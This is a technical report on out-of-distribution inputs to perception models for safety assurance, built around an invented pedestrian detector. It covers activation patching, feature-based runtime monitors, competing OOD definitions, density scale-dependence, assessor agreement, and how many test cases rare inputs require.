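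These claims are all about detectors trained in a certain way. Retraining also produces a new network, which may detect people under umbrellas but miss cyclists that the old one detected. The team has to repeat the ordinary tests before it can say the fix made the car safer.

### Replacing a signal inside the network

Retraining tells the team little about what happens inside the detector when it misses someone. For that, researchers use activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal signals, or activations, with signals recorded while it processed a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) breaks the experiment down into three runs of the same network. For a pair of umbrella scenes, they would be:

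1. Run the detector on the scene without the umbrella, in which it finds the person, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the scene with the umbrella, in which it misses the person.
3. Run the umbrella scene again, but at one layer and one place in the image, replace the activations with the stored ones. Let the later layers calculate as usual.

If the box now appears, the replacement signal was enough to correct the error in that scene. The team repeats this for other layers, places and pairs to find where the signal matters.

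A signal inside a model can carry information about more than the part of the input it represents. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches, trained to count objects. The researchers copied the middle-layer signal for one object in a two-object image and inserted it at the same object's position in a one-object image. The network's answer changed from one to two, although the image still contained one object, so the inserted signal must have contained information about the total.

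A signal from a scene in which the detector found the person may contain the answer "person here", in which case inserting it would produce a box without correcting anything. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026), which studies errors of models that answer questions about images, avoids this by taking the replacement signal only from images with a different correct answer. If the model then gives the right answer for the image it got wrong, it can't have copied that answer from the inserted signal. The pedestrian team could take signals from a scene with a much shorter person and check that the new box fits the taller person in the original scene.

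The direction of the replacement also matters. Suppose the detector gives the person a score of 0.8 without the umbrella and 0.2 with it, and draws a box above 0.5. Restoring one signal in the umbrella scene raises the score only to 0.3, so the signal seems unimportant. But replacing the same signal in the clear scene with its umbrella version lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3, and the box disappears. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two effects differ by an interaction term,

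$$\underbrace{0.8 - 0.3}_{\text{removing the signal}} = \underbrace{0.3 - 0.2}_{\text{restoring it}} + \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{interaction}}$$

which measures how much the signal's effect depends on the rest of the network. Here the detector needs this signal together with others. The interaction is negative if either of two signals would be enough for the detector to find the person, because removing one then does little harm while the other remains. In the language model GPT-2, some components act as backups in this way, and researchers see their role only when they remove the main ones as well. Removing one component at a time underrates them.

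Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two directions ranked a language model's components almost identically when the paired inputs were very similar, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation fell as low as 0.10 for less similar inputs. Rendered pairs that differ only in the umbrella are therefore a good starting point, but the team should still test both directions.

### Removing a feature

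A network usually doesn't have one unit for heads and another for umbrellas. Many researchers assume instead that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that we can write the signal **z** for one part of the image as a sum of a few features,

$$\mathbf{z} = x_1\mathbf{d}_1 + x_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots$$

where **d**<sub>j</sub> is the direction of feature *j* and *x<sub>j</sub>* its strength. Dictionary-learning programs look for a set of directions such that only a few features are active at once.

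In a feature ablation, the team subtracts one feature, *x<sub>j</sub>***d**<sub>j</sub>, from the signal and runs the remaining layers. Suppose one feature is active on both shop awnings and umbrellas. If the missed person's box appears when the team removes this feature, the feature was suppressing the detection. As a control, the team removes other features of similar strength, since any disturbance might flip a borderline score. Ablation can't repair an error caused by a missing feature, such as one for heads. Instead, the team can remove the head feature in scenes where the detector succeeds and see whether the boxes disappear, or patch it into scenes where the detector fails.

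Such tests can help choose between explanations that retraining leaves open. If the umbrella scenes still produce a signal for shoulders and legs in the middle layers, shrinking the images can't have destroyed that information, and the later layers must be making poor use of it. Reading the information from a layer doesn't prove that the network uses it, so the team would also need to change the signal.

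Internal evidence is less useful for explaining why training produced a weakness. An internal difference between a robust network and a fragile one may have nothing to do with robustness. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) tests this in vision transformers by changing one property of their attention patterns by increasing amounts during training and comparing networks trained from the same seed. The largest change was half the difference in that property between two standard training methods, but robustness to out-of-distribution images did not change accordingly.

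### Features in a vision-based landing system

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik et al., 2026) uses features as evidence for a safety argument. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal "situation representation". The network in the paper finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and other software can use them to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

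The network, a vision transformer, divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The final stage, called the head, uses these descriptions to score the patches for each corner and takes a weighted average of their positions. The head has only about 1,500 parameters, so nearly all the computation needed to locate the corners has to happen earlier, when the network produces the patch descriptions. The dictionary-learning algorithm K-SVD found 512 features, no more than eight of which describe any one patch. Together, the 512 features account for over 90% of the variation in the descriptions examined.

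The researchers then divided the features into "content", such as runway markings, and "style", such as the colours typical of one simulator. The images come from four sources that render runways differently. For each feature, the researchers measured how often it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. They classed the half of the features with the lowest ratios as content and the rest as style. Among the examples they inspected, content features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and style features responded to textures and rendering artefacts.

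To show that the output relies on content, they gave each feature the score

$$\text{score}_j = \lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_j \rVert \times \text{average of } |x_j|$$

where **W** holds the weights of the head. A feature scores highly if the head gives its direction a large weight and the feature is often strongly active. Content features received 82% of the total score, with a standard deviation of 5 points over five seeds.

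This is encouraging, but it isn't a causal test, because Valentin and colleagues didn't remove any features and leave ablation to future work. The score can be high for a feature that has no effect. For example, a feature that was equally strong in every patch would raise all the patch scores by the same amount, and their weighted average wouldn't change. The scoring may also favour content features, since features that are often active tend to have steadier rates.

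Another reason for caution is that reliance on content can't explain the difference in performance between two versions of the network, as the researchers acknowledge. The version first trained on a large general collection of images had a median error of 1.9 pixels on test images. The version trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels, but its share for content was almost the same, at 80%.

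They also built a runtime monitor, which checks for missing features while the system operates. It combines the features active in the image into a probability that the prediction is usable,

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

where *a<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if feature *j* is active and 0 if it isn't, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Because of the limits on *b* and *β*, the monitor distrusts an image by default, and each active feature can only raise its trust. A penalty on the weights leaves about 34 of the 512 features in use, and 78% of these are content features, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

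Valentin and colleagues call an image "out-of-model-scope" if its internal representation lacks the features the output relies on. Everywhere else in this report, the term means an input on which the model's output is wrong, whether or not the input is unusual. An image can meet one definition without meeting the other, because a network may place the corners wrongly when all the usual features are active, or correctly when some are missing.

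The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning there is a 96% chance that it scores a randomly chosen acceptable image higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. The acceptable images were crops that contained the runway, and the unacceptable ones were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. So the test shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in the picture. The network's average error was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, because of a small number of difficult images, many with runways that were hidden or partly out of frame. The study doesn't report how many of the errors on these images the monitor would catch, and a safety case would need that number.

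The monitor does give a reason for each rejection. It can list the runway features that did not appear, whereas a conventional OOD detector may report only that an image is unusual. An engineer could then test the suspected feature by patching it in.

### Explanations on unfamiliar inputs

The landing study used images from the same four sources both to extract features and to sort them into content and style. The researchers point out that if all four sources share a trait such as clear skies, a feature that depends on it would count as content. An explanation that holds for those images may therefore fail in bad weather, where it matters most.

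Experiments with other networks suggest that this is a real problem. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits, small parts of a network that are meant to account for one behaviour. A circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may work poorly for crocodiles in water. The paper's method runs the search on many random subsets of the photographs and keeps only the components that are selected consistently. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on out-of-distribution images than those from ordinary methods. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only small changes to the set of photographs used in the search. The improvement on out-of-distribution images is an empirical finding, so a circuit could still fail to explain the network's behaviour under a new kind of shift.

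Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, identify a mechanism. A feature dictionary learns the directions in which activations vary most on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar ones, the network may use other directions, which the dictionary represents poorly. They measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

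where the two terms describe the directions the network uses on the unfamiliar inputs and those the dictionary covers. They prove that any mismatch loses some of the signal. Rotating the dictionary towards the new directions made its explanations of language models more faithful, at least as much as retraining it did. The method needs no labels, but it does need a collection of unfamiliar inputs from which to estimate the new directions.

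A single person in a carnival costume doesn't provide such a collection. The landing system's dictionary would have a similar problem with a very strange runway. Its program describes every image with up to eight of the 512 known features, choosing the closest ones, and the monitor registers only which features are active, not how well they fit. A strange object could therefore activate the right features for the wrong reason. Checking how much of the signal the features leave unexplained might catch some of these cases, but the team has hardly any examples of such inputs to test the check on.

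## Deciding which inputs count as out of distribution

The team has to decide which inputs are strange before it can collect more of them. The usual definitions of "out of distribution" give different answers for the same image.

One definition counts an input as out of distribution if it falls outside the written operational design domain (ODD). Another counts an input as out of distribution if it is improbable under the distribution that produced the training images.

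Other definitions depend on what has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic shift as the arrival of classes the model has never seen and so cannot label correctly. Covariate shift changes how things look but not their correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in *p*(*x*) but not in *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the image and *y* is the label. It also counts a change of meaning as semantic shift, since *p*(*y*|*x*) can change while the images stay the same.

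The table applies all four definitions to inputs for the invented pedestrian detector.

| Input | Outside the written ODD? | Improbable under the training distribution? | New class or changed meaning? | Familiar class, changed appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a carnival costume, dry street, noon | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| Snowy street, with thousands in the training set | Yes | No | No | No |
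| Deer under street lamps | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Person seen through a scratched lens | Unclear, because the ODD doesn't mention the lens | Depends on the training images | No | Yes |
| Person on an e-scooter, after the manufacturer decides that riders count as pedestrians | No | No | Yes | No |

No input gets the same answer in every column. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers count only entirely new classes as OOD, while others include changes of style, context or domain. Under the narrow definition, only the deer qualifies. Even the deer is debatable for a pedestrian-only detector, because the correct output is no box, and the detector may well produce that.

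Theorists often use a different definition. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) draws each test input from an unfamiliar distribution with probability α and otherwise from the familiar one, and calls an input OOD if it came from the unfamiliar one. Two identical images can therefore differ in whether they count as OOD. The definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it doesn't help an assessor who has only the image.

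### A map of the world, the ODD and the model

Hodge and colleagues draw a map that separates some of these meanings. W is everything the system could ever encounter, C is the ODD, and M is the region the model has learned. M only approximates C, so part of C lies outside M, usually because the developers could not collect enough data. M also has gaps inside it, labelled B, which come from the model's structure or its training.

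The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare sign that appears in few training images may lie inside C but outside M. A sign belongs to B if the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score and the resulting model did not learn that sign.

The map is useful because it makes people specify what an input is out of distribution *with respect to*. The Chinese sign is OOD with respect to the ODD. Hodge and colleagues class the other two as OOD with respect to the model, although both are inside the ODD. That label seems too broad for the gaps in B, because the training set might contain 5,000 pictures of a sign that the model still failed to learn. If we call that sign OOD, the term becomes another name for the model's errors, and "it made an error because the input was OOD" becomes circular. Such a sign is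 better described as out-of-model-scope.

Nobody can specify the boundary of M directly. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people write an ODD in terms of what they find important, such as fog or road layout, while the model works with arrays of numbers. In their example, the detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus. A clear view of a painted wall would satisfy almost any written ODD. They propose examining the model to find the domain it has learned, but say they are unsure how feasible this is.

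### Why "improbable" depends on the scale

A definition based on probability doesn't settle which inputs count as out of distribution, because two people with the same data can get different numbers. Practically no photograph occurs twice, so the probability of any exact image is close to zero. Researchers therefore use a density, which is roughly the probability of landing in a small region around the image, divided by the size of that region. The size, and therefore the density, depends on how we measure the image.

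Suppose we describe each image by one number, the brightness *x* of a patch of road, stored on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented training set, its density is *p*(*x*) = 0.5 + *x*, so bright patches are more common than dark ones. Image files usually store something close to the square root of the light that reached the sensor, so *y* = *x*² is roughly the physical amount of light. The change-of-variables formula gives the density on this second scale:

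$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|dy/dx|} = \frac{0.5 + x}{2x}$$

| | Dark image | Bright image |
|---|---|---|
| Stored brightness *x* | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Density on the stored scale | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| Amount of light *y* | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Density on the light scale | 3.00 | 0.76 |

The dark image is less probable on the stored scale, and the bright image is less probable on the light scale. If we flag the 10% of images with the lowest density, we flag the darkest tenth on the stored scale and the brightest tenth on the light scale. Both calculations are correct and use the same images.

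*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the problem remains even when the density is exactly right, so more data or a better model wouldn't help. Le Lan and Dinh argue that rewriting an input in a form that preserves all its information should not change whether it counts as an anomaly, but with density methods it can. Under weak assumptions, there is a scale on which every input has the same density, so none is improbable. For the road patch, that scale is 0.5*x* + 0.5*x*².

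The dependence on scale disappears if we compare two densities. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*) is the same on every scale, because changing the scale divides both densities by the same factor. Suppose OOD images were spread evenly over the stored scale, with a density of 1. The ratio would be 1/0.60, or 1.67, for the dark image and 1/1.45, or 0.69, for the bright one. On the light scale, the ratios are 5/3 and 0.53/0.76, which are the same apart from rounding. The dark image is the stronger OOD candidate whichever scale we use.

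However, calculating this ratio requires the distribution of OOD images, which we don't know. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking inputs by low density is the best possible method if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the chosen representation. So an engineer who flags low-density images and expects this to work well is assuming something about what OOD inputs look like, usually without writing it down.

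### House numbers and cartoons

In early experiments with real images, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) trained a generative model, which learns the density of its training images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They expected the model to give photographs of house numbers a lower likelihood, meaning a lower density, than new CIFAR-10 photographs, but it gave them a higher one. House numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, where a lower figure means a likelier image. Each image consists of 3,072 values, one per dimension, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

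One proposed explanation is that the most likely outcome need not be a typical one. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet we would be astonished to see it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore flagged inputs whose likelihood was far from the usual value, whether too high or too low. This worked in several of the difficult cases. But Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality also depends on how the data are represented. In a representation where every input has the same density, every input passes the test.

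*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images get the highest likelihoods. It corrected the likelihood score for image complexity, with results comparable to the best methods of the time. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found a similar pattern in newer generative models. The images with the highest likelihoods were blurry or resembled cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) suggests that such models rarely produce these simple images because the region of high density around them is so small that it contains almost no probability.

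Many researchers now estimate the density of features that a pretrained network extracts, instead of the density of pixels. Järve and colleagues found that this can match leading OOD detectors. However, the choice of network then matters in the same way as the choice of brightness scale. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) estimated the density of the same CIFAR-10 photographs using features from three networks. The table gives the AUROC for using low density to separate each kind of foreign image from familiar ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

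| Source of features | House numbers | New classes | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

A blurred photograph of a dog is hardly unusual by DINOv2's features but very unusual by ResNet-50's. Bhuyan combines these two networks with a third and flags an image if it is improbable enough under any of them, which gives an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all the test collections. This is a good approach for someone who doesn't know which kind of change to expect. But as a definition of out of distribution, it still depends on which networks are included, and a fourth might flag images that the first three don't.

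### One label for many changes

A tester can give a pedestrian in a scene an umbrella or take it away, and two teams told to add a low, opaque umbrella will produce much the same picture. If both teams are told to make the scene out of distribution (OOD), one may add snow while the other scratches the lens or puts the pedestrian in a mask. In the notation used for interventions, do(OOD = 1) could therefore describe any number of experiments, unlike do(umbrella = 1), which describes only one.

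The average effect of being OOD therefore depends on the mix of changes the testers happened to include. Suppose carnival costumes raise the invented detector's miss rate by 2 percentage points, and a scratched lens raises it by 40. In a test set with equal numbers of each, being OOD appears to add 21 points. With nine costumes for every scratched lens, it appears to add 5.8 points, although the detector is the same.

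Real out-of-distribution test sets mix different kinds of inputs. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained a network only on simulated dawn scenes and treated everything else as out of domain. Their 13,921 out-of-domain images include spring, summer, winter, sunset, night, fog and several kinds of rain. The network was much less accurate on these images than on new dawn scenes. We can't tell from that comparison whether summer daylight reduced accuracy at all, or whether most of the loss came from fog and darkness.

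The label "out of distribution" also doesn't identify a remedy. Hodge and colleagues list causes of covariate shift that include a blurred camera, a loose sensor mounting, software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. The remedies would be, respectively, to clean the lens, tighten the mounting, correct the code, collect more data and restrict sales. Burton lists "distributional shift" as a cause in his analysis of pedestrian detection, but nobody can test that cause until someone specifies what shifted.

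An image is OOD only relative to a training set, so the team can also make it in-distribution without changing the image. The team can add several hundred images of carnival costumes to the training data, retrain the detector, and check whether it now finds the person. This is a good experiment, but it tests whether a shortage of carnival costumes caused the error, which is again a specific cause.

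We also can't assume that an error on an OOD input happened because the input was OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was right on 65.13% of one set of OOD data, so most of these inputs produced no error. Some of the errors on the other 35% might also have occurred on familiar images of the same difficulty. An accident report that gives the cause as "OOD input" therefore doesn't establish whether the input's unfamiliarity contributed to the error.

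I think most safety engineers would accept that a car can slow down without identifying what is strange about a scene. Similarly, a smoke alarm is useful even though it can't distinguish burning toast from a burning sofa. A broad category can trigger caution without naming a cause, provided that it coincides with errors often enough to justify the false alarms.

But treating every kind of shift alike can make a model less accurate. Li and colleagues point out that we often want a model to cope with noisy images or a new camera rather than reject the images. When they trained a network to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10% across their test collections. A car that treats every worn lens like an unknown object may also brake far too often. The manufacturer can use the broad category while the car is driving, then sort the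 recorded alarms into specific conditions that engineers can test one at a time.

### When nobody can inspect the training set

So far we have assumed that the team knows what was in its training set. But many teams now start with a network that another company trained on an enormous collection of images, then train it further on their own photographs. The team's 80,000 pedestrians may include no carnival costumes, while the earlier collection may include thousands. Whether a costume is OOD then depends on which set we compare it with.

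If the supplier has not published its training data, nobody outside the company can check whether an input was in it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training set, so a benchmark can show that its images differ from those in common collections but not that they were absent from the model's training. The same doubt affects published results for OOD detectors. Bhuyan uses CIFAR-100 as a source of classes that are new compared with the CIFAR-10 photographs used to estimate the density. But the three networks that supply the features were trained on much larger collections, which may well have included similar objects.

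Broad pretraining makes some inputs less strange, but out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can still be hard to detect. Li and colleagues tested a very large DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data. They gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real OOD detector would not have. Its AUROC on a difficult collection was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect, because the model's features for some unfamiliar images were indistinguishable from those for familiar ones.

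A manufacturer in this position should define OOD relative to a reference set that it holds and can search. It can then truthfully say that the set contains no carnival costumes, but this doesn't show that the network has never learned from one, and a safety argument shouldn't imply that it does. The written ODD has the advantage that an assessor can apply it without knowing anything about the training data.

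### A definition that two assessors would apply alike

Aviation engineers have come closest to definitions that people can check. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe an operational design domain by listing parameters and their permitted ranges. Their example is a machine-learning component for use during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. Two assessors with the same instruments would therefore agree that a take-off at Mach 0.2 from an airport at −500 feet is an outlier for the model but an ordinary input for the component around it.

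Checking an input against the ODD tests only the parameters that someone thought to list. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would have been outside it if the ODD had included another parameter. The carnival costume may be such a case, since the invented car's ODD has no parameter for clothing. Assessors need a way to report these cases because the check can't identify them.

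For the pedestrian detector, a usable definition would specify:

- **The reference set.** A fixed, dated version of the 80,000 labelled pedestrians.
- **The unit.** One person in one image, or one person followed over a sequence. Sämann and Gross could not separate their two groups from single images, but could do so completely by averaging over 50.
- **The properties.** A list that covers clothing, carried objects, posture, lighting and the state of the lens, with example pictures for each value.
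- **The threshold.** A person counts as OOD if fewer than 100 people in the reference set share the same value of any listed property.
- **Anything else.** If something looks strange but isn't on the list, the assessor records it separately and describes it.

Under this rule, a person with a low umbrella is OOD for the original detector, because the training set had only 60 examples, and stops being OOD once the team adds 2,000 more. The threshold of 100 is arbitrary, but anyone can check the count against it. We also have to specify which combinations of properties count, since every image becomes unique if we combine enough of them. The assessors should also record what kind of change they see, so that costumes and scratched lenses can later be treated as separate conditions.

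To test the definition, the team can give two assessors the same images, say 1,000 of them, and have them work separately without seeing the detector's output.

| | Second assessor: OOD | Second assessor: not OOD |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: OOD | 20 | 15 |
| First assessor: not OOD | 15 | 950 |

They agree on 970 images, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But each called only 35 images OOD, so they would agree on about 93.2% of the images even if each had picked 35 at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance,

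$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.970 - 0.932}{1 - 0.932} \approx 0.56$$

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raw counts are just as telling. At least one assessor called 50 of the images OOD, and they agreed on only 20 of those.

Because OOD inputs are rare, a random sample of road images may contain too few to test the definition. The team can add images already picked out as unusual, but it should report results for the random and selected images separately, since kappa changes with the share of OOD images in the sample. After rewording the definition, the team should test it again on new images, preferably with assessors who did not help write it.

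The disagreements show which part of the definition needs work. If 24 of the 30 concern dirty or scratched lenses, and the assessors nearly always agree about clothing, the manufacturer can start collecting evidence about unusual clothing while it works out how to measure dirt and scratches on a lens.

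## How many cases are needed when the inputs are rare

Once assessors agree on which inputs are OOD, the manufacturer can count them. Suppose it fits the hypothetical car with a runtime monitor that flags OOD inputs. In its safety case, the manufacturer claims that the monitor misses at most 1% of them, and it has to work out how many OOD examples would support that claim.

### 299 examples without a miss

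Suppose the claim is false, and the monitor misses slightly more than 1%. It then catches a single OOD input with a probability just under 0.99, and *n* independent ones in a row with a probability just under 0.99<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence, the team needs a test that such a monitor would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

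So the monitor has to catch all 299 examples. When the permitted miss rate *p* is small, the number of examples needed is close to −ln(0.05)/*p*, or about 3/*p*, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from ISO 21448, where it determines how far a car with automatic emergency braking must drive without braking needlessly.

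Good monitors often fail this test too. A monitor that misses 0.5% of OOD inputs fails 78% of the time, and one that misses 0.1% fails 26% of the time.

If the monitor misses one of the 299, the results support only an upper limit of about 1.6% on its miss rate. A team that wants to allow for misses has to plan a larger test from the start.

| Misses allowed | Examples needed to support a 1% limit |
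|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

If a tester collects another 174 examples after one miss in 299 and then uses the second row, a monitor with a 1% miss rate has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions. In their model of the ISO procedure, a failed test means starting a new one, if necessary after changing the system. Sequential tests avoid the problem by fixing the rules for continuing in advance, but their main benefit is flexibility rather than a reduction in the minimum number of examples.

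If the engineers retrain the monitor on the input it missed, they need new examples to test it, because the old results describe the previous version. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below a human driver's, and adds that any change to the car's code likewise invalidates the evidence.

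The examples must also be independent. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only 4 were distinct and the other 48 differed from those only in irrelevant objects. If a monitor caught all 52 of 52 independent OOD inputs, the team could claim that its miss rate is at most 5.6%. If it caught all 4 of 4, they could claim only that the rate is at most 53%. Three hundred pictures from one carnival parade may likewise count as only a few independent examples.

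### Thirty million encounters to label

An encounter is one person followed until they leave the frame. If one encounter in 100,000 is OOD, the team needs about 30 million encounters to expect 299 OOD ones. Someone has to label all 30 million, because labelling only those the monitor flags would leave out every OOD encounter it misses. At ten seconds each, the labelling takes about 83,000 hours, or about 50 years of work for one person.

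If labellers wrongly call one ordinary encounter in 10,000 OOD, they add about 3,000 false examples to the 299 real ones. The team can quickly remove most of these by checking all 3,300 again. Overlooked OOD inputs are a bigger problem. The labeller and the monitor may both miss a person in a grey costume against a grey wall. The team then doesn't count the monitor's miss, so it overestimates the share of OOD inputs the monitor catches.

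### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. Among 10 million encounters, 100 are OOD, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,999,900, or about 500,000. The probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.99999} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}300}$$

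On a benchmark with equal numbers of OOD and ordinary images, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. The difference comes entirely from how common OOD inputs are.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half of the alarms on the road to be right. The team could test for this rate more easily than for missed OOD inputs, because ordinary encounters are plentiful. About 315,000 of them without a false alarm would be enough.

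A false alarm may do little harm if the car only slows slightly, though this monitor would slow it for one pedestrian in twenty. The alarms are also a poor source of cases for engineers studying what goes wrong, because the engineers would have to look through about 5,300 alarms for each OOD input they found.

### Explaining a miss without comparable cases

Suppose the records contain five people in carnival costumes, and the pedestrian detector missed two of them. At its usual miss rate of 0.2%, it would miss two or more people in about one of every 25,000 groups of five, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But all five were at the same parade, standing behind barriers that hid their legs. The detector misses about 40% of people whose legs are hidden, whatever they are wearing, which matches two misses out of five, so the costumes may have made no difference.

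To adjust for the hidden legs, as was done for distance in the low-sun example, the team would also need pictures of costumed people in full view. The records contain none, and more pictures of people behind the barriers wouldn't provide any.

Combinations of rare conditions are even rarer. If one person in 10,000 wears a costume, and one image in 10,000 independently comes through a scratched lens, the two occur together once in 100 million encounters. The 30 million labelled encounters would have only a 26% chance of including at least one such case. Yet the combination may be much worse than either condition alone. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces these vehicles' safety problems to rare critical events combined with driving environments that vary in many ways.

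A single accident rarely decides between rival causes. Suppose the detector misses a person in a costume, half hidden behind a van. One engineer blames the van and expects the detector to miss 40% of people hidden like that. Another blames the costume and expects it to miss 50% of people dressed like that. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the costume explanation should now get a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. A second accident of the same kind would raise this to only 61%. The team would learn far more from one costumed person in full view, because the two explanations predict very different miss rates for that case.

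Engineers can still edit the costume out of the recorded image and run the detector again, as in a paired test. This may settle what caused that miss. To support a claim about costumes in general, they would have to render many other costumes, and they have few real examples to check the renderings against.

Rarity also makes it harder to tell whether a pattern has an underlying cause or arose by chance. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for unexpected patterns in recorded scenes and attributes them to triggering conditions not yet modelled, but it acknowledges that randomness in the data could also produce a rare pattern.

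### Estimating the share of kinds nobody has seen

The manufacturer can at least estimate how much it has yet to see. Suppose it logs unusual events and sorts them into kinds, such as "person in an animal costume" or "person carrying a mattress", and that after 1,000 events, 120 kinds have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher, estimates from these counts the probability that the next event will be of a new kind.

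Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that an unusual event is of kind *k*. The event after the first *n* is the first of that kind with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>n</sup>. In a log of *n* + 1 events, kind *k* appears exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*p<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>n</sup>, because its one appearance can fall in any of *n* + 1 places. Adding up over all kinds gives

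$$\frac{E[\text{kinds seen once in } n+1 \text{ events}]}{n+1} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n = E[\text{unseen share after } n \text{ events}]$$

*Forking* (2026) applies this identity to the possible continuations of a text, but the identity holds for anything drawn independently. In practice, the team divides the number of kinds seen once by the total number of events, which gives 120/1,000, or 12%.

The 12% applies only to unusual events. If one encounter in 100,000 is unusual, a new kind should turn up about once in 830,000 encounters. The true unseen share also varies from one log to another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound under which this share exceeds its average by 5.5 percentage points or more in at most 5% of logs of this size.

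*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the estimate applies only to the total. The missing 12% could consist of 120 kinds that each make up 0.1% of unusual events, or of 120,000 kinds that each make up 0.0001%. A few thousand more events would reveal most of the kinds in the first case, but in the second the team could log events for years and hardly reduce the unseen share.

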